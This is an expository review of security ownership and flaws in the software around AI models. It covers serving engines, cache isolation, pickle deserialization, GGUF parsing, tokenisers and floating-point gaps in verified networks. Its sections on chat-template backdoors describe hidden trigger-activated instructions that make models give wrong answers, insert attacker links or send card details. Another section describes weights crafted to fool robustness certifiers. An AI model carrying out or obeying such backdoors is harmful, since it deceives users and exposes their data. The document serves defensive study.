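Recent surveys mostly ask which executive is responsible for AI, whereas in 2020 the question was whether an organisation would assign anyone at all. The largest recent survey was run by ISACA, a professional body for auditors and security managers. *AI Pulse Poll Reveals Rampant Uncertainty on Enterprise Landscape* (2026) reports responses from more than 3,400 people who work in IT audit, governance, security, privacy and emerging technology. Asked who would be ultimately responsible for AI, 28 per cent said the board or executives, 18 per cent said the chief information or technology officer, and 13 per cent said the chief information security officer (CISO). Another 20 per cent did not know. More than half did not know how quickly their organisation could halt an AI system after a security incident.

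Someone may be responsible even if a respondent doesn't know who. Even a clear answer guarantees little, because a board can be ultimately responsible for everything the company does when nobody has tested the parser. The figure on halting a system may be more informative, because halting one requires advance preparation, which auditors and security staff would be expected to know about.

Acuvity, a company that sells AI security products, asked who leads AI security. According to Security Magazine, the chief information officer led it in 29 per cent of enterprises, the chief data officer in 17 per cent, infrastructure teams in 15 per cent and the chief information security officer (CISO) in 14.5 per cent. In other areas of security, the magazine says, the CISO usually has the main responsibility.

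CISOs give a different impression. In a survey of 113 of them in April and May 2026, 81 per cent of those who were optimistic about managing AI risk said they owned the budget for AI security, compared with half of the pessimists, according to Security Today (2026). Clearly defined ownership of AI governance was also more common among the optimists, at 74 per cent against 40 per cent. IANS, a security research and advisory firm, and Artico Search, a recruitment firm for security executives, organised the survey, according to IT Brief Australia. Both firms have a commercial interest in IANS's conclusion that long-term confidence comes from clear accountability and a security team with enough capacity and money. Clear ownership may make CISOs confident, or well-run companies may simply have both clear ownership and confident CISOs.

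The three results are compatible, because a CISO can hold the budget while another executive leads the work, and people tend to see their own department as central. The most likely problem for the shop's parser is that the chief information officer, the CISO and the infrastructure team each have a genuine claim to AI security but leave the testing to the others, as can happen between companies. Whatever their titles, the testing depends on whether one of them has given an engineer the task.

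### Job definitions and advertisements

Official job definitions come closer to listing individual tasks. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) maintains the NICE Framework, a common vocabulary for describing cybersecurity work. Its work roles consist of tasks, with the knowledge and skills each task requires. The framework also has competency areas, which are subjects for people to learn. A NIST (2024) poster describes work roles as focused on the work and competency areas as focused on the learner.

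NIST's *NICE Framework Components v2.1.0* (2025) lists AI security as a competency area, with 70 statements of what a person should know and 20 of what a person should be able to do. The competency area contains no tasks, so an employer can use it to decide what to teach a security engineer, but not to determine which engineer has to do what.

The same release changed the area's description. The earlier version, which CISA reproduces, began with the ability to "secure Artificial Intelligence (AI) against cyberattacks" and to keep it contained where people use it. The new one refers to understanding AI systems and using them "in a secure manner". Taken literally, the new wording fits an office worker who must avoid pasting customer records into a chatbot better than an engineer who protects a serving engine. The 90 statements are more detailed and may still cover the engineer's work.

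In April 2026, NIST's *NICE Framework Components v2.2.0* (2026) added a work role for managing cybersecurity risks in the supply chain, but none for AI security. The new role comes closest to covering a borrowed parser. Someone who holds it should notice that their organization depends on code from a volunteer project and ask how the volunteers handle flaws. Testing whether the parser mistakes a quotation for a tool call is a different kind of work. The release also filled in a competency area for combining development, security and operations, which it describes as making security a "shared responsibility". That advice is useful mainly to teams that already know who does what.

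Neither of NIST's summaries of these releases mentions tokenisers, chat templates, samplers, serving engines, output parsers or agent harnesses. The national framework is specific enough to name some technologies. For example, it includes a statement about knowledge of virtual private network systems and software. It may include this because private networks are older, and employers have been hiring people to run them for decades.

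The US military's own catalogue includes a more specific role, DoD Cyber Exchange's *AI Risk & Ethics Specialist*. Its skills include identifying the security risks of AI projects, finding rare but serious risks in training data, and testing machine-learning algorithms. So at least one official job includes AI security, although combined with assessing bias and ethical concerns. The skills concern data, algorithms and projects, and a person could have all of them without ever reading a parser's code.

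Mink and colleagues wrote that they knew of no certification in the subject, so clients couldn't require one. CompTIA (2025), which certifies IT workers, has since published the objectives for an exam called SecAI+, part of which covers securing AI systems. Candidates have to know how to use public lists of threats to language models and machine learning. The objectives divide an AI project into stages such as data preparation, model selection, deployment and monitoring. A certified engineer would therefore know at which stages to think about security, but would have to work out which software each stage contains.

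Job advertisements should show what employers ask for, but published analyses have not looked for individual components. *Prompt Engineer* (2025) examined 20,662 advertisements from April 2025 for five kinds of AI and data jobs. Only 72 were for prompt engineers, who write the instructions for a model. None of the five was a security job, so the study can't show whether security teams were hiring people to protect AI products. It does suggest that a new kind of AI work could become common without creating many dedicated jobs, and that employers were giving this work to existing staff.

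The same seems to be happening with security. *Who Governs Data in the AI Era?* (2026), a study of job advertisements for privacy workers, cites a cross-country comparison showing that employers increasingly added AI skills to existing security roles. NIST likewise chose a competency area over a separate role. A security engineer or platform engineer may therefore look after a company's serving engine, and a search for "AI security" jobs would miss that person.

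Reading the advertisements in full might not help much. *What Skills Do Cyber Security Professionals Need?* (2025) compared cybersecurity advertisements with posts on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers ask each other technical questions. The posts named more frameworks, tools and programming languages, which the advertisements often left out, while the advertisements had much more about communication and project management. Employers who often omit the programming language are unlikely to mention the tokeniser. A company's internal list of who receives an alert when each program fails would be better evidence, but companies rarely publish such lists.

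### Buyers, builders and protection without an owner

All the interview studies rely on people's accounts of their own work, which outsiders can rarely check. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), which draws on 22 interviews, explains that companies usually red-team in confidential settings and that academic projects also stay confidential until publication. After assessing the risk, two large multinational companies refused to let Bieringer and colleagues interview their staff. Companies with the most elaborate security arrangements may therefore be the least likely to appear in such studies.

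It also matters whether a company builds its AI or buys it. Only two of the 28 organisations in the 2020 study had built their systems from scratch. A company that rents a model may reasonably have nobody responsible for the tokeniser, because the vendor runs it. If the vendor has nobody responsible for it either, there is a gap. None of the interview studies traced one component through both companies, and none set out to interview the people who maintain shared software such as vLLM. The studies show buyers passing responsibility to suppliers, much as Widder and Nafus found with ethical harms, but not whether the suppliers accept it.

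Even where nobody is responsible, a system may have some protection. Eight of the 15 people Bieringer and colleagues interviewed mentioned measures that make attacks on models harder, often without having security in mind. Some had a person check the model's results, and others retrained the model regularly to make it more accurate. Grosse and colleagues found in a survey that organisations had more protective measures if they had already experienced attacks, expected to be attacked, or had used machine learning in production for longer. The number of employees made no significant difference, although a large company can more easily spare someone for the job.

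However, naming an owner can create false confidence. The bank's manager told Mink and colleagues that he was not very worried about attacks on his models because the security team would be the first line of defence. But clients could query those models, and the team's general protections would not stop a dishonest client from using the answers to extract private training data. The shop could make the same mistake by assigning its parser to a security team that checks only who can log in to the server. It might be safer with an engineer who tests the parser whenever the model changes, even if she has no formal responsibility for it, though that protection could end when she leaves the company.

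## Security tests of the software around the model

Since 2024, security companies and university researchers have tested much of the software that a request to an AI model passes through, whether or not anyone was responsible for it. They have found serious flaws in serving engines, model files and chat templates, but have paid less attention to tokenisers and output parsers.

### Bugs that users reported

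Liu and colleagues took their 929 bugs from the public issue trackers of llama.cpp, vLLM, DeepSpeed, MLC-LLM and TensorRT-LLM, as they stood in December 2024. They traced the bugs to 28 causes in five groups. Some groups are much easier to notice than others:

| Group of causes | Examples | Crash | Wrong output | Other symptoms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Faulty algorithms, misuse of other software | 245 | 88 | 101 |
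| Environment | Incompatible chips or software versions | 237 | 15 | 50 |
| Configuration | Settings, new models, simultaneous requests | 153 | 26 | 65 |
| Input and output | Tokenising, reading requests, formatting replies | 16 | 13 | 12 |
| Resources | Memory and cache | 22 | 3 | 12 |

(Some bugs count more than once.)

Of the environment bugs, 78 per cent crashed the engine, so the operator at least knows that something is wrong. Only 39 per cent of the input and output bugs caused a crash, and about a third gave wrong output instead. There were only 41 input and output bugs, including 12 from splitting text into the wrong tokens, but the count leaves out bugs without obvious symptoms that nobody reported.

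Liu and colleagues also recorded how users recognised wrong output. Of 102 such bugs, 37 produced garbled characters, 20 meaningless text, 15 replies of the wrong length and 13 endless repetition. The other 17 gave answers that varied even with all randomness switched off. A fluent reply with one wrong digit in an order number would show none of these signs unless somebody ran the request twice.

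People found these bugs while using or running the engines. The study does not sort the bugs by whether an attacker could exploit them, though some affected the separation between users. In llama.cpp, for example, one sampler kept a running value in a variable shared by all the engine's workers, so one request could affect the words chosen for another running at the same time.

### How a shared cache can spoil someone else's answer

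Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing*, went looking for faults of this kind. Their main concern was the key-value cache, whose blocks several requests can share. They withhold the exact trigger of the bug they studied most closely, but a fault of this type can develop as follows:

1. Customer A sends a request. The engine stores the intermediate results in a block and notes in an index which text the block belongs to.
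2. A's request ends, or A closes the window. The engine marks the block as free but keeps its contents, in case another request starts with the same text.
3. The cache fills up. The engine gives the block to customer B, whose results overwrite A's.
4. The engine should now delete the old index entry. If it does two things in the wrong order, the entry survives.
5. Customer C's request starts with the same text as A's. The engine finds the old entry, skips the computation and continues C's reply from B's results.

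All three customers sent ordinary requests. The fault depends on when the requests arrived, so a tester who sends one request at a time will never see it.

Zhao and colleagues therefore built a fuzzer, GRIEF, that varies whole timetables of requests. It shifts the times, inserts cancellations and joins pieces of two timetables together, while watching for crashes, delays and suspicious reuse of cache blocks. When a reply looks wrong, GRIEF replays the requests with randomness switched off and finds the first position *p* at which the old and new replies differ. It then compares the log-probabilities that the replay gives to the two tokens at that position:

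Δ = L_p(new token) − L_p(old token)

If the old token is among the likeliest few and Δ is below a small threshold, the two tokens were almost equally likely, and GRIEF classifies the difference as harmless. If the old token was much less likely, the engine probably computed the first reply from the wrong data. This rule will miss some real faults, but it reduces false reports.

The researchers ran GRIEF for eight hours on each of vLLM and SGLang, with a very small model. They report 15 vulnerabilities, although the counts in their table add up to 13: seven failures of isolation between requests, four severe slowdowns and two crashes. The engines' developers confirmed ten, including all seven isolation failures, and two flaws have CVEs.

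To see how an isolation failure affects users, they gave a larger model school arithmetic problems in three situations: alone, alongside a normal request, and alongside a request that triggers the bug. In one problem, a woman receives 24 baby outfits from a friend, twice as many at a party and 15 from her mother. The model answered 87 when it ran alone. Alongside the triggering request, it left out the friend's 24 and answered 63 in all ten trials, though the reply was fluent and correctly formatted.

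The wrong answers stayed identical when the researchers replaced the trigger's text with unrelated text. An attacker could therefore make another user's answer wrong but not control what it said, and the trigger's words did not leak into the reply. This result is hard to reconcile with the paper's description of one symptom as a value copied from another request.

The slowdowns also triggered no error reports. In one test on vLLM, eight clients normally waited about 12 milliseconds for the first token of a reply. Another client then repeatedly sent a permitted but demanding request, one at a time, for 47 minutes. In that time, only 16 of the other clients' requests received a first token, typically after 19 seconds. The demanding request had slowed the single loop that runs the engine for all clients. In SGLang, GRIEF took about two minutes to find a combination of individually valid requests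 that crashed the server. The server crashed some time after receiving those requests, so the log showed normal activity just before the crash.

The other testers' usual methods would probably miss the isolation failure. A red-teamer would blame the model for the answer 63, and operations engineers would see a server answering without errors. Ordinary fuzzers send malformed input and wait for a crash, but here the input is valid and nothing crashes. Formal verification could in principle prove that one request never affects another, if someone first described the scheduler, the cache and their timing mathematically. Zhao and colleagues used a method from application security, but they had to redefine what counts as an input and as a failure.

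The researchers ran their tests on their own servers. How much harm such a bug would do elsewhere depends on the operator's settings and on whether strangers share an engine. The developers' confirmations are still good evidence that the bugs are real.

### A mistake copied from engine to engine

Large models run on many processors at once, so the parts of a serving engine send one another messages over a network. According to Oligo Security's *ShadowMQ*, the company's researchers noticed in 2024 that Llama Stack, Meta's software for building applications on its models, read these messages with pickle. Pickle is Python's own format for saving data. A pickle contains instructions for rebuilding the saved object, which can include running any command. Llama Stack did not check who had sent a message, so anyone who could reach the connection could run commands on the server.

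Meta fixed the flaw. Oligo Security then found nearly the same code in other engines:

| Project | CVE | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Meta Llama Stack | CVE-2024-50050 | Replaced pickle with a safe text format, October 2024 |
| vLLM | CVE-2025-30165 | Made a newer, safe version of the engine the default, May 2025 |
| NVIDIA TensorRT-LLM | CVE-2025-23254 | Added a check on who sent the message, May 2025 |
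| Modular Max Server | CVE-2025-60455 | Replaced pickle with another format, June 2025 |
| SGLang | None | Incomplete fixes |
| Microsoft Sarathi-Serve | None | Still vulnerable |

The last two rows show the situation in November 2025, when the report appeared. Developers had copied the code from one project to the next, sometimes line for line. SGLang's vulnerable file opens with a comment that it was adapted from vLLM, and Modular borrowed from both projects for its server.

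The flaw's severity depends on who could reach the connection. The Hacker News (2025) gives two severity scores for the Llama Stack entry, 6.3 and 9.3 out of 10. Oligo Security, which sells software that detects such flaws in running programs, found thousands of connections of the same type open to the internet. But many other programs use the same messaging library, and Oligo says only that some of the connections clearly belonged to working AI servers. The company demonstrated the attack on two engines but does not report any real attacks.

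Application security specialists have known for years that pickle is unsafe for untrusted data, so finding this flaw took no new theory. This supports the view that familiar methods would work on serving engines if somebody applied them. It also fits the argument about modular software, because a developer who copies a file from a respected project may assume that someone there has checked it. A single repair would have been enough if the engines had shared one library, but they had separate copies, so each project had to learn of the flaw and decide what to do.

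A red-teamer typing into a chat window never reaches this internal connection, and a proof about the model would not cover it. Operations engineers could have blocked the attack by closing the connection to outsiders, even without knowing about pickle, but only if they knew the engine had opened it.

### Why opening a model file can be dangerous

Some model files are themselves pickles, so loading one can run whatever commands its author put in. Hugging Face scans uploaded files for this.

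Model files in formats that avoid pickle can still corrupt memory. A file in GGUF, the format llama.cpp uses, begins with a description of its contents, including how many blocks of numbers it holds and their shapes. The engine uses this description to decide how much memory to reserve and how far to read. If the description doesn't match the data and the engine doesn't check, it may write past the end of the reserved memory and overwrite whatever the program keeps there. This usually crashes the program, but in the worst case an attacker can choose what to overwrite and take control.

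*Breaking Local AI Runtimes* (Tokarev and Itach, 2026) reports ten vulnerabilities in llama.cpp, which also runs inside popular desktop programs such as Ollama and LM Studio. Tokarev and Itach, who work for the security company Cyera, concentrated on three boundaries between different kinds of code: the code that reads GGUF files, the connection to Android apps, and the bundled web server. They looked for moments when one part of the program deletes something that another part is still using. To find them, they worked out what happens when everything runs in order, then imagined two such sequences running at the same time.

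The researchers say they could not complete the disclosure process with llama.cpp's maintainers, so another organisation, VulnCheck, assigned the CVEs. On 1 June 2026, five of the ten flaws still had no patch, and the researchers published their own patches. Although this is only one side's account, it shows that outsiders can describe flaws in a very widely used engine in detail without getting them fixed. Dozens of projects had also copied the Android code by using llama.cpp's sample app as a model for their own.

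A flaw in vLLM shows how a component can become unsafe when somebody else's software changes. Some users send vLLM numbers instead of text, and vLLM loads them with the PyTorch library. According to *vLLM deserialization vulnerability leading to DoS and potential RCE*, an entry in OSV's public database of flaws in open-source software, PyTorch 2.8.0 stopped checking certain compressed tables of numbers by default. A malicious table could then make vLLM write outside its memory. Each team could reasonably expect the other to do the check, because vLLM accepts data from strangers and PyTorch had been checking its own format.

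### Altered chat templates

Many model files include their chat template, usually written in the templating language Jinja2. In 2024 security researchers found that a library for using llama.cpp from Python ran these templates without restrictions, so a malicious template could run commands on the computer. The library's developers fixed this by running templates in a sandbox.

Two studies that first appeared in February 2026 examine attacks through templates that stay within the sandbox's restrictions. The attacker changes only the template, not the model's weights, then publishes the file for others to download. When a user's message contains certain words, the altered template adds a hidden instruction to the model's input. Otherwise it produces exactly the same text as the original.

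In *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models from seven families. They asked each model 500 factual questions in each of four conditions, using a clean or altered template with or without the trigger words. Together, the altered template and the trigger words reduced average accuracy from 90 to 15 per cent. Either one alone changed it by less than two percentage points on average. The wrong answers were plausible. For example, one model said Nikola Tesla's father had wanted him to become a doctor, when the correct answer was a priest. With both the altered template and the trigger words, accuracy ranged from 0.2 per cent for the largest Llama model to 68 per cent for a small Qwen model.

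A second hidden instruction told the models to include a web address that the attacker had chosen. They did so in 90 per cent of replies when the address was visible, 81 per cent when it was in a hidden comment and 67 per cent when it was in code. Three of the models gave similar results on four serving engines, as one would expect, because the template takes effect before the engine's own computation starts.

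Agents were vulnerable too, though less consistently. On AgentDojo, a standard test of whether attackers can misdirect agents, the altered template succeeded in 61 and 69 per cent of cases with two models and 19 per cent with a third. In all four trials of a separate demonstration, a shopping agent sent fake card details to the researchers' server and then completed the purchase normally. Defences against prompt injection helped little because they examine text from users and web pages, while the hidden instruction arrives with the system's own instructions. One defence cut an attack's success rate from 83 to 36 per cent but also stopped the agent from completing any legitimate tasks.

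Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *BadTemplate*, tried a similar attack on six open models that were sorting texts into categories. The hidden instruction told the model to choose a particular category whenever the trigger appeared. Success ranged from 100 per cent to no better than chance. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters almost always followed the instruction when classifying film reviews, while a Mistral model sorting product reviews into six categories chose the attacker's category 17 per cent of the time, about the rate expected by chance. The paper also reports very high success rates for three closed models. The researchers could not change those models' templates, so they put the instruction in the system prompt instead. These results therefore show only that the models follow instructions.

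Much the same is true of the high success rates in both studies. A template has the same authority as the shop's own instructions, which developers train models to obey, so a more obedient model is easier to misuse in this way. The studies add evidence about whether anyone would notice the change.

Fogel and colleagues uploaded several altered models to Hugging Face, and the platform's checks for malware, unsafe pickles and other known dangers raised no warning. Wang and colleagues had the same result. They also asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to read 40 altered templates five times each. It called them malicious in 15 of the 200 readings and raised no false alarms about clean templates. A newer model might do better, although an instruction to put certain reviews in a certain category doesn't look obviously malicious to a reader who doesn't know what the template is for.

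These scanners look for code that attacks the computer, and the altered template contains none. A red-teamer who doesn't use the trigger words will see the model behave normally. A proof about the weights remains valid because the weights have not changed, and an operations engineer sees no errors. The people who found the problem came from a security company, Fujitsu and a Chinese university, and they took the idea of a hidden trigger from research on poisoned training data. AI researchers had also begun to study templates for other reasons. Fogel and colleagues cite work showing that a model may comply with requests it would normally refuse if its template differs from the one used in training.

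Fogel and colleagues reported the problem in June 2025. Hugging Face replied that the problem was not a vulnerability in its system, and LM Studio said that users are responsible for reviewing the models they download. Both positions are defensible, since neither company wrote the templates. But a business that downloads a model has probably never heard of its template, so in practice nobody reviews it.

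The simplest defence is to compare a downloaded template with the one the model's original developer published. This would produce many false alarms, because many people change templates for good reasons. However, Hugging Face's 1.8 million GGUF files contained only 3,130 distinct templates in April 2026, few enough for somebody to review each one. An attacker could still disguise the added lines.

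### Tokenisers, output grammars and output parsers

If someone swapped the entries for two digits in a tokeniser's vocabulary file, the model would calculate with the wrong numbers even though its weights were intact. A scanner for malicious commands would not detect the swap because the file would contain no suspicious code, but comparing the file with the original would reveal it immediately.

The code that uses the file can also fail. Two of the ten llama.cpp flaws, each with a severity score of 9.2 out of 10, involve tokenising. An operator can set the server to unload an idle model to save memory. If a request arrives just before the model is unloaded, it may pass the check that the model is loaded, and the server may begin tokenising it while another part of the program deletes the vocabulary. The tokeniser then reads memory that may already contain something else. Tokarev and Itach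 found the problem by examining how long each object stays in memory, which required no knowledge of language. Their method would not reveal that a tokeniser had split "4471" wrongly.

Corgea, a security company, lists 100 advisories for vLLM, including some duplicates. One concerns the conversion of token numbers back to text. A caller could submit numbers to decode, and vLLM did not limit how much text it produced.

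Output grammars have a different weakness. If the shop wants every reply to contain an order number and an amount, it gives the engine a rule describing the format. Some short rules take extremely long to process, so whoever supplies the rule can keep the server busy. Corgea's list includes such a flaw in one of the libraries that vLLM can use to enforce formats. It is described in the advisory's title as a "missed sibling" of an earlier flaw, so the developers had evidently fixed the problem in one place and left it in another. Liu and colleagues also collected a bug that crashed a vLLM server when a user asked for a reply in a set format.

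These flaws fit the LangSec argument that complicated input formats lead to vulnerabilities. But the dangerous input was a rule or a request from a user, which application security specialists already distrust. The parser that extracts tool calls reads text from the model, and there is less evidence about this parser. Zhao and colleagues list tool calls and output formats as features that GRIEF could test in future.

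Ordinary fuzzing would catch a parser that crashes, but not one that treats a quoted tool call as a real one. To find such a mistake, a tester could write a known tool call in the model's format, surround it with ordinary text and check that the parser recovers exactly that call. The tester could then put the same call in a quotation and check that the parser recovers nothing. The tester would need to know the format the model learned in training, which the parser's developers may not know.

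### Which flaws get published

A researcher who fuzzes a tokeniser for a month and finds nothing has little to publish, and a security company has even less reason to announce that a popular engine is safe. The published studies therefore can't show what share of tests find flaws. They are still evidence that particular flaws existed, and that evidence is strong where developers confirmed the flaws.

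The number of reported flaws depends on how closely people examine the software as well as on its quality. vLLM's long list of security advisories may mean that it has many defects, that many people examine it, or that its developers are unusually willing to disclose defects. The evidence also comes from software that outsiders can inspect. Liu and colleagues left out closed engines because they could not see their bug reports, and Zhao and colleagues tested no commercial service.

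Ordinary software has many flaws too. In 2026 Anthropic used its model Claude Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model reported 23,019 possible vulnerabilities, or at most 23 per project on average. The company expected nearly 3,900 of them to be both real and serious, or fewer than four per project. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser while testing the same model. But Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) says that Mythos found only one minor vulnerability in curl, a small and heavily audited program for transferring data, and raised four false alarms.

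The ten flaws in llama.cpp fall well within this range, so they don't show that AI software is worse than other software. They don't show that it is equally good either, because two people found them by reading selected parts of the code, and Firefox is a far larger program. A fair comparison would use the same tool for the same amount of time on a serving engine and on, say, a database of similar age and size. The result for curl suggests that repeated auditing leaves little to find, so a crash after two minutes of fuzzing is a sign that few people had fuzzed SGLang before.

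### Auditing by AI

If a model can audit code cheaply, whether a component gets audited may depend less on which profession finds it interesting. Project Glasswing, which Anthropic launched in April 2026, is the largest trial of this idea to report results. About 50 organisations used Mythos Preview to examine their own software and together found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities that they rated high or critical. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 further participants in June.

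It is unclear whether the project covered AI frameworks. Its first partners included NVIDIA, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, according to *Anthropic*, a Help Net Security news report. NVIDIA develops TensorRT-LLM and Microsoft develops DeepSpeed, so both could have examined their own frameworks. Anthropic also says that the open-source projects it scanned support much of its own infrastructure, but its May update names no serving engine, tokeniser or parser. Anthropic was withholding most details until users had installed the fixes, so the omission is weak evidence either way.

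The practical gain in finding flaws is also uncertain. Epoch AI counted serious vulnerabilities from 21 notable organisations and found that they exceeded the 2025 level by 142 per cent in April 2026 and 262 per cent in May. The rise coincided with the release of Mythos Preview, but also with heavy new spending, including up to $100 million in credits from Anthropic. Older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. The security company Aisle reproduced many of Anthropic's published examples with smaller and cheaper public models, according to Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity*. But recognising a known flaw is easier than finding a new one, so this doesn't show that those models could have found the flaws themselves. Epoch AI concludes that Mythos was clearly better than earlier models at exploiting flaws. In finding them, its main advantages were probably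 fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws were serious.

If older models could already do much of the work, cheap auditing doesn't depend on access to one restricted system. A company can have a model read a tokeniser's code for the price of the computing, without offering the credit or payment that a human auditor usually wants. Anthropic has promised to scan any open-source package it adopts in future, which would include even a parser that no researcher had taken an interest in.

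People still have to choose what to scan and check the results. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) suggests that the benefits may depend less on fully autonomous hacking than on how well people direct and validate the models. Results are easiest to check when the flaw lets an attacker crash a program or take control of it. Epoch AI attributes Mythos's low rate of false alarms partly to its skill at writing exploits, because a working exploit proves that the flaw is real. Flaws such as a tokeniser splitting a number badly or a template adding an unwelcome instruction have no such proof, because the auditor first has to know the correct output.

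Vulnerabilities take longer to fix than to find. By 22 May 2026, Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious vulnerabilities to open-source maintainers, who had patched 75. Many of the reports were recent, and Anthropic probably missed some patches, but several maintainers said they were severely short of time, and some asked the company to slow down. In contrast, customers of Anthropic's commercial scanning tool patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks, using a less capable model. Anthropic attributes the faster repairs largely to customers fixing their own code, while open-source repairs usually depend on volunteers.

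An organization that scans its own copy of a parser can repair it the same day, even if the volunteers who wrote it take months to reply. It would then have to maintain a private version and repeat the repair whenever it installed an update. Better scanning would have made little difference to the response to an altered chat template in 2025, because Hugging Face and LM Studio both received an accurate report and neither considered the problem its own to fix.

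## Differences between the model that was checked and the program that runs

An altered chat template changes a model's replies without changing its weights, so earlier tests of the model no longer describe what users get. The same mismatch can arise without an attacker. Researchers prove things about a mathematical description of a model, and companies evaluate one version of it under chosen settings. But the customer in the shop's chat window gets replies from a running program with its own arithmetic, settings, instructions and compiler (the software that translates code into a form a particular chip can run). Experiments on small networks show how a proof can fail when the network runs, and AI companies have reported similar mismatches in widely used products.

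### What a robustness proof covers

Most of the experiments concern image classifiers. A neural network verifier tries to prove that a classifier is robust at a picture x, meaning that every picture x′ within a distance ε of x gets the same label:

for all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, label(x′) = label(x)

The distance measures how much the pixel values have changed. A proof therefore covers every small enough change, including those no tester would think to try.

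Most verifiers assume that the network computes with real numbers, which can have endlessly many digits. Computers normally use floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits. The common 32-bit format, float32, keeps 24 binary digits, or about seven decimal ones. Around 100,000,000 it can represent only every eighth whole number, so adding 1 has no effect:

(100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 = 0

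(100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 = 1

With real numbers, both lines would give 1. A network adds up long lists of products, and different chips and numerical libraries add them in different orders. Two programs can therefore run the same weights on the same picture and get slightly different scores, even though neither has a bug.

Rounding can also break a property that a proof relies on. Some networks use the function SoftSign, x / (|x| + 1), which in exact arithmetic never falls as x rises. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives a case where it does fall in float32. The result is 0.9375 at x = 15 but 0.93749994 at about x = 15.000003.

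### Verified networks that fail when they run

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, turned such small errors into counterexamples. They used MIPVerify, a verifier that is supposed either to prove robustness or to find a picture that refutes it, on classifiers of handwritten digits and small photographs. Their search had three steps:

1. Darken a natural picture until the verifier can only just prove it robust.
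2. Use the verifier to find the permitted alteration that comes closest to changing the label.
3. Make tiny random changes to the altered picture, without exceeding ε, until rounding errors tip the running network into giving a different label.

They did this for five ways PyTorch can compute the same type of layer, two on ordinary processors and three on graphics chips. Each had its own pattern of rounding errors, so each needed its own search. The experiment disproves the guarantee, but it doesn't suggest that an ordinary photograph is likely to be misread, because the pictures had to lie almost exactly on the edge of what the verifier could prove.

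An attacker who supplies the network has an easier task. Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, used rounding errors to build networks that were less robust than the verifier calculated. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) reports that other researchers have since hidden a backdoor that responds to the computing environment, such as the order of addition or the numerical precision. Such a network could pass every test on the developer's computer but misbehave on the customer's.

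Murray asked whether a more cautious method would be safe from rounding. Suppose the classifier's preferred label leads a rival by a margin m. A Lipschitz constant L limits how fast this lead can shrink as the picture changes, so the certifier approves the picture if, for every rival label,

m > L × ε

The certifier overestimates L, which might have left enough margin to cover the rounding errors. To test this, Murray attacked a certifier he had helped develop. It had a formal proof of correctness and did its own calculations in exact fractions.

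For three normally trained networks, he found false certificates only at values of ε between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002, which are too small to matter in practice. At the usual values, between 0.141 and 0.3, a search around the certified test pictures found none.

Murray then changed the weights of the digit classifier as an attacker might. He added 1,000,000 to each value in the last hidden layer and changed the output layer to subtract the effect. With exact arithmetic, the two changes almost cancel. In float32, rounding loses digits of the useful signal next to the large number, just as the 1 was lost next to 100,000,000. Accuracy fell only from 98.40 to 98.33 per cent, and the certifier still approved 9,549 of 10,000 test pictures. For 24 of these, Murray found another picture within ε that the network labelled differently. The same change produced 204 false certificates for a classifier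 of clothing and 370 for one of small photographs, or 2.5 and 7.9 per cent of those issued. The search may have missed others.

These results are fairly reassuring for a company that trains its own classifier, but less so for one that downloads a stranger's network and accepts it because it passed a verifier's check. The problem was found by formal verification researchers, who were best placed to find it. Red-teamers would have been unlikely to notice it, because the altered networks classified nearly all pictures correctly.

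### Proving things about the deployed program

Murray's remedy is to work out a limit E on how far rounding could move the margin, and to require m > L × ε + E. The new certifier rejected every certificate that he had refuted. It also approves fewer pictures, although measuring the network's behaviour beforehand in 64-bit arithmetic recovers some of the loss:

| Classifier | Certified, assuming exact arithmetic | Certified, allowing for rounding | Certified, with prior measurement |
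|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 95.74% | 95.50% | 95.65% |
| Clothing | 83.65% | 82.16% | 82.98% |
| Small photographs | 46.12% | 18.90% | 32.95% |

The certifier approves nothing at 16-bit precision, yet specialised AI chips often use 16-bit or even 8-bit numbers. Murray also leaves fused operations (several steps combined into one for speed) and hardware-specific routines to future work, though a serving engine's kernels contain many of both. A smaller gap is that a proof assistant checked the theory behind the tool, but nobody has verified the Python program that applies it.

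In *Spec2Weights*, Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues (2026) avoided most rounding by having a language model write the weights of small networks from plain-language specifications, mostly as small whole numbers or short binary fractions. Float32 computes a sum exactly, in any order, if the absolute values of its terms add up to no more than 2²⁴ (16,777,216) units. The example with 100,000,000 goes wrong because it exceeds this limit. They certified 12 of 15 networks for every input in a stated range. One of the 12, which checks the final digit of card numbers, is certified for all 10¹⁶ possible 16-digit strings.

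The largest of these networks has fewer than 200,000 weights, and the researchers say that an ordinary program is simpler when the rule is used on its own. Their list of settings that invalidate the proofs matters more for large models. It includes 16-bit arithmetic, some compiler options for faster calculation, and two fast methods for processing images. One network that measures distances in a maze is exact for more than a million steps in float32, but gives wrong answers from step 684 in 16-bit arithmetic. An operations engineer who turned on 16-bit arithmetic for speed would get wrong distances and no error message.

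A verifier may also check the wrong network. It usually reads an exported copy, and some export tools record only the operations performed in one trial run, so the copy omits any other path the network can take. *TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses a single definition of a network both to run it and to prove things about it. It still treats the routines that run on graphics chips as an outside interface and does not prove them correct.

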